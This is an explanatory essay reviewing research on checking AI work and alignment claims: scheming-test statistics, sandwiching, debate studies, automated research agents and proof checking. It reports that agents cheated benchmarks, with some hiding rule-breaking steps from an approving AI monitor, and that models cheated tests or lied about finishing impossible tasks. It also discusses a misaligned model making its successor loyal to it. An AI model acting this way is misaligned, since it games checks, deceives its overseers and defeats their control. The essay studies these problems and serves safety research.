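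Their main example is the overall safety assessment of a new AI system, which estimates how likely it is that the system is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Developers can't put the system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal activity, and decide how much it proves when taken together.

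Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that a system is scheming, and the system passes *n* tests. A harmless system always passes. A scheming one passes each test with probability *q*, but there is also a probability *s* that the tests share a weakness that lets a scheming system pass them all. The probability that the system is scheming after it passes every test is

$$\frac{p\,[s + (1-s)\,q^n]}{p\,[s + (1-s)\,q^n] + (1-p)}$$

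Let *p* and *q* both be 50%. If the tests share no weakness, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that they share one, ten passes reduce it only to about 17%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would still leave it at about 17%.

A reviewer who checks the ten test reports one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them, because the mistake is in how the developer combined them. Splitting the judgement into parts doesn't reveal this mistake and may hide it, which is why Bowkis and colleagues doubt that recursive reward modeling or debate will work here in their current form. A critic could still help by suggesting that the tests share a weakness, and a person would understand the suggestion. But the person would then have to decide whether *s* is nearer 1% or 20%, and couldn't settle that by searching a text or running a program.

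The same researchers expect the problem to be worse when AI does the research. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so their results are less independent than those of separate human teams. They can also produce far more evidence than a small human team, making it harder to tell which results depend on the same assumption.

### Harm that appears later

Wentworth gives another example of work that is hard to check, even in hindsight. A company has 100 workers, who each make one part of an expensive product that can launch only once. One worker makes a backup connector. When the launch fails, the worker still can't tell whether the connector was at fault, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project in itself.

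In most of the experiments, by contrast, the checker's answer could be scored immediately. Participants in Anthropic's study even saw the correct answer after each question. The software firm that He and colleagues followed is a partial exception, because the researchers could not tell whether unreviewed code would slowly become harder to maintain.

Scientists can cope with slow feedback because later research exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance through which light was supposed to travel. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in it until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon it. The error lasted decades but did little damage. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe, it may release the system before anyone finds the mistake.

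People disagree about how often that would be catastrophic. The commenter who cited the sandwiching study against Hubinger also argued that developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. He expected progress to be gradual enough that no single new model could seize decisive power. Hubinger agreed that a single model probably couldn't take over the world directly, but he worried that a misaligned model could help design its successor and make that successor loyal to it. The developers would see no failure to learn from, and the problem would pass to a more capable system.

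They disagree about whether failures will become visible while people can still correct them. We can't learn much about that from an experiment that lasts an hour and ends with the right answer, however good the checkers are.

### When no expert can grade the result

Cotra hoped that methods that work in sandwiching experiments would keep working once models surpass every expert. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hubinger commented on a draft of her proposal. Both then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is very difficult.

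Yudkowsky saw some value in the experiments. Researchers could build a system that doesn't mislead people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it worked. He thought this test would be fair only if the researchers didn't try too many times or use too capable a system. He also agreed with Cotra that it is safer to run into serious problems while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

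What he objected to was the step from these experiments to superhuman systems. He wanted researchers to list the conditions that had held in their experiment and might not hold later, and he suggested some himself:

- The AI could not model human psychology in detail.
- Training had put little pressure on it to find answers that people would accept.
- It had faced the same kinds of situation in testing as in training, whereas a very capable system would change the situations it meets.

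Later experiments suggest that these conditions matter. In Hackenburg's study, AI systems changed people's minds more than elite debaters did, so we can no longer safely assume that models are poor at influencing their supervisors. In Kenton's mathematics experiment, a judge worked well at first but became less reliable as training rewarded solutions it accepted. Anthropic's participants faced neither problem, because nobody trained the model on their decisions.

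Yudkowsky also pointed out that an answer key doesn't reveal what goals a system has learned from training, even in Go, where a program can tell for certain who won. He was more hopeful about methods that show a model's internal reasoning. Hubinger shared that preference and feared that people trying to build a useful medical adviser, for example, would spend most of their time on engineering unrelated to alignment. Cotra partly persuaded him by replying that researchers who just tried to make models honest might correct only the mistakes that people already notice.

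Expert opinion is also a poor answer key when experts and laypeople disagree and neither is mistaken. One reader of Cotra's proposal asked what it would mean to train a model on the judgements of people who oppose abortion and then grade it on its agreement with experts who support abortion rights. Wentworth answered that the values that matter most for safety are so obvious that nobody debates them. For instance, an AI told to fill a cauldron should not flood the room. If he is right, the objection rules out sandwiching for some moral questions, but not for those on which survival might depend.

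The main response to the lack of experts is to develop methods on tasks whose answers the researchers know but withhold from everyone else, then use those methods on tasks that have no answer key. Sandwiching does this, and it is a sensible way to discard methods that don't work. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure how well a method does on the harder tasks, so to trust it there, they have to predict how it will carry over. Yudkowsky's list describes what could make that prediction wrong.

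### Research that people can judge only by thinking about it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these problems in a 2025 essay on using AI to do alignment research. He sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Studying what happens inside a model |
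| Conceptual | Thinking and arguing | Deciding what the threats are and whether a safety plan covers them |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a fairly weak one of judging conceptual work. Philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about questions their predecessors argued over, whereas physicists have settled many of theirs. He also doubts that AI help can always make up for this. He suggests that a huge team of online workers with no physics training would probably judge new string theory research badly, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it.

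But he notes that people don't need to judge superhuman research at the outset. His first goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and people already judge research at that level when their colleagues produce it. However, they can usually assume a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and they would need separate evidence of that for an AI.

His main answer to the problem of conceptual work is to turn as much of it as possible into experiments. Ideas about deceptive AI and scalable oversight began as theory, and researchers could test some of them once models had improved enough. He proposes automating experimental alignment research first. Developers could then do a great deal of this research to test oversight methods and study models' internal workings, and use what they learn to automate conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that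 reaching his first goal won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he accepts that any argument that such a system is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to put the evidence together.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that experimental work is easy to check. An agent that tests other models for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and what the results mean. They imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which lets the model under test work out that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

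Later experiments will usually expose a wrong conclusion about how today's models behave before anyone relies on it, so Carlsmith's comparison with physics and biology seems fair for such claims. But nobody can safely test what a much more capable system would do if it had the chance to cause serious harm, so claims about that rest on conceptual argument until it is too late for the answer to help.

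### Claims that the public disputes

Contested public questions are one possible test of judging without an agreed answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judges were 68 people chosen for their views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. Either copies of GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true, or a single copy acted as a consultant.

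Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64% to 71% among people with mainstream views and from 62% to 69% among the sceptics. Debate therefore didn't just push people towards what their own side believed.

In consultancy, a single misleading adviser can do a lot of harm. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions. Consultants were somewhat more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. When the judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge switched to it 75% of the time.

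The researchers also measured whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. By this measure, judges' confidence after consultancy would have been less useful to a supervisor than no statement of confidence at all, and their confidence after debate only slightly more useful.

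These claims had an answer key, even though the public disagrees about COVID-19. Experts had checked them against journal articles, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* kept only those that reliable sources could settle. It also gave the AI advisers relevant sources to cite. The study is good evidence that debate can help people who start with strong beliefs, but much weaker evidence about questions that experts can't settle.

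### Research graded by the people who asked the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such questions. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer matches what the model was designed for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus a separate allowance for computing, to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

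They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas. But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in much the same ways.

AI systems also reviewed the agents' papers. One reviewer was a copy of the agent that could see only the finished paper, and the others were outside tools. The final AI reviews included many of the same objections that the human experts raised.

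| Human expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|
| The agent seems to have hand-picked the main traits it studied | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed list of words may measure the topic instead of the style |
| A few failed attempts can't show that no method works | Failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that there is no advantage |

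Nobody had planted these flaws, and they are matters of judgement that no program could have tested. This is some of the best evidence that AI reviewers can help with the kind of work critics worry about. A model could also identify what was wrong with a paper and still be unable to write a better one, as one would expect if checking research is easier than doing it.

Kirgis and colleagues are careful about this conclusion, because both papers were bad. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Testing whether these reviewers can tell good research from bad would require giving them good papers too, such as the ones the human authors wrote.

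The reviews were also hard to use. They listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the flaws as about equally important. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight. When a review criticized the basis of a paper, the agents usually added caveats instead of starting again. A person might have made better use of the reviews, but the study didn't test whether the reviews would have helped the human graders.

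Even the human grades are not ground truth the way a test result is. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Anonymous peer review avoids those biases but is very inconsistent. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a second review. In-depth grading by the original authors is probably more informative, but it takes days of an expert's time, which is why there were only two papers.

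### When a benchmark does the judging

Agents running the same model did much better on problems with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or giving in to their mistaken beliefs. Public benchmarks already measure all ten. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

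$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They then combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these values. A method that scores 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by improving only on the easy benchmarks.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the behaviours from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

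That comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If the scores contained random noise of about two points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about five points better than it was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also say their results concern failures people can already measure, which they contrast with tasks such as scalable oversight.

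The contrast with the rejected papers still suggests that agents do much better when they have something to score their work against. The two studies don't show how much better, because they gave agents different tasks, tools and amounts of time. But the pattern supports Carlsmith's advice to automate the measurable work first, and also the critics' concern that success on that work may be weak evidence about the rest.

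Benchmarks can also fail as answer keys. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The researchers also monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark. Others hid rule-breaking steps, such as using benchmark data, from the AI monitor that had to approve their code. The 2.4% is a minimum, because it can't include cheating that went unnoticed.

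Impossible tasks show this tendency more clearly, because whoever sets them knows that any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. A score can therefore replace human judgement only if somebody also checks how the system achieved it.

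### Proofs, and the cost of rejecting what nobody can check

Mathematics is unusual because a proof can be beyond most readers and still be definitely right or wrong. In the First Proof challenge, AI systems try to produce complete proofs for ten research-level problems. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and explains in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. At least two of the problems had been open for years before the experts who posed them found solutions.

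The organisers found the checking difficult too. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, says that the AI systems made mistakes one would not expect from anyone who understood the words. Bowkis and colleagues predicted that reviewers would struggle with AI errors that don't resemble human ones. Experienced readers' knowledge of where people tend to go wrong helps them less here. For the second round, the organisers planned to pay anonymous mathematicians to do the reviewing. Scientific American warns that subtly wrong proofs may soon arrive faster than people can check them.

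Mathematicians can also have a computer check a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results whose arguments came from an AI system. The company's staff helped translate the proofs into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Readers then only have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one and decide whether it is interesting. They don't have to follow the argument, however long or strange it is.

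A journal could therefore reject any proof that a computer hadn't checked. It would seldom lose a good result permanently, because the authors could translate the proof into a form a computer can check and resubmit it.

The same policy takes more work where nobody can write down precisely what they want. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him. He could confirm every step and still not know whether its assumptions about his values were right. He also argues that stating exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. Stating precisely what it means for a system to be safe is at least as hard as either of these.

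Part of the overall assessment of any powerful new system is always a matter of judgement, so a developer that rejected every safety argument it couldn't fully verify would have to reject that assessment and could not release the system. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this outcome, in which developers know they have failed to find a solution, from one in which they wrongly believe they have succeeded. Developers who know they have failed can still choose to wait before releasing the system.

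Carlsmith doubts they would wait for long. He expects AI to speed up the work of making systems more capable, and thinks that if safety research still depends on a small number of people, they will probably not have enough time. Automating the research that people can check would shorten the wait, but he says slowing down would still be extremely important.
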